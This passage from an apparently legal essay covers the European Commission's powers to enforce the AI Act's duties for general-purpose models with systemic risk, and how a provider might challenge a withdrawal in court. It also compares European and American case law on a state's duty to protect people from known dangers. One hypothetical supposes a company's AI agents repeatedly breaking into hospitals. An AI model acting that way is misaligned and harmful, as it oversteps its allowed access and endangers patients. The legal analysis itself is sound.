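These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides. In an urgent case, the Commission may act first and hear from the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

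A provider could challenge a withdrawal in the EU's General Court, which can suspend the decision while the case continues. The provider would probably first invoke the Charter's freedom to conduct a business, which judges let governments limit fairly easily, and its right to property, which covers intellectual property. The Charter's procedural rights to a hearing, reasons and an effective remedy may be more useful. If the Commission acted on an evaluation that it refused to explain, the provider could win without disproving the danger.

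A developer could also invoke freedom of expression. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights let an electronics company rely on that freedom after Swiss officials stopped it from showing Soviet satellite television at a trade fair. The judges reasoned that restricting the means of receiving information also restricts the right to receive it. A developer could make the same argument about restrictions on downloading weights, without first having to prove that the weights are speech. Even if that argument succeeded, the restriction could still pass the proportionality test, since the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows limits on expression for public safety and the protection of health. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on the systemic-risk duties yet.

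### When a government knows of a danger

The Convention also obliges the 46 member states of the Council of Europe to protect life. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip. An expert report had warned the authorities of that danger about two years earlier, but they had neither fixed the tip nor moved the families living beside it.

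*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a much more diffuse danger. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that heatwaves threatened their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. By 16 votes to one, the judges found a violation of the right to private and family life, which they read as including protection from serious effects of climate change on life and health. Switzerland had set no adequate limit on its total emissions and had missed an earlier target. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the association did not have to prove that a better policy would have prevented a particular illness.

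The court rejected the claims of four individual women because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough. It let the association sue on behalf of people at risk, but stressed that this was a special rule for climate cases.

A campaign group could use the judgment to argue that a government must have some working system for controlling dangerous AI. Its case would be strong if officials had ignored specific warnings, such as repeated reports that a company's agents were breaking into hospitals. It would have much more trouble arguing from the risk of extinction. The Strasbourg judges relied on scientific reports that governments had accepted, and on targets that Switzerland had set for itself. AI researchers have not reached that kind of agreement about extinction.

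### Three differences from American law

Americans can rarely sue their government for failing to protect them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits what the state may do but generally does not require it to protect people from private violence. A legislature can create such a duty by statute. In Europe the duty already exists, but *Kalkar*, the collider order and the climate decision show how much freedom it leaves governments to decide what to do.

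The burden of proof differs less than slogans about precaution suggest. In *Pfizer* the EU institutions had to produce scientific support for their ban, and the collider complainant had to give a coherent account of the danger she feared. The burden moves to the company when a statute requires permission or creates a presumption. German reactor operators had to supply evidence that their plants were safe, and a provider whose model exceeds the AI Act's threshold has to show why the model is an exception to the presumption. Congress could write similar rules for AI as a product, but the First Amendment would make it much harder to put that burden on a speaker.

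European and American judges both defer to officials on difficult science. The German court said that judges cannot settle a scientific controversy and should check whether the government considered all tenable views. The Supreme Court said something similar about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas*. American judges review the government's decisions much more closely when they apply strict scrutiny, as in *Brown*. A developer who wanted to publish model weights in the United States would therefore argue first about whether weights are speech. In the EU, the developer would do better to show that a test for dangerous capabilities would protect the public as well as a ban.
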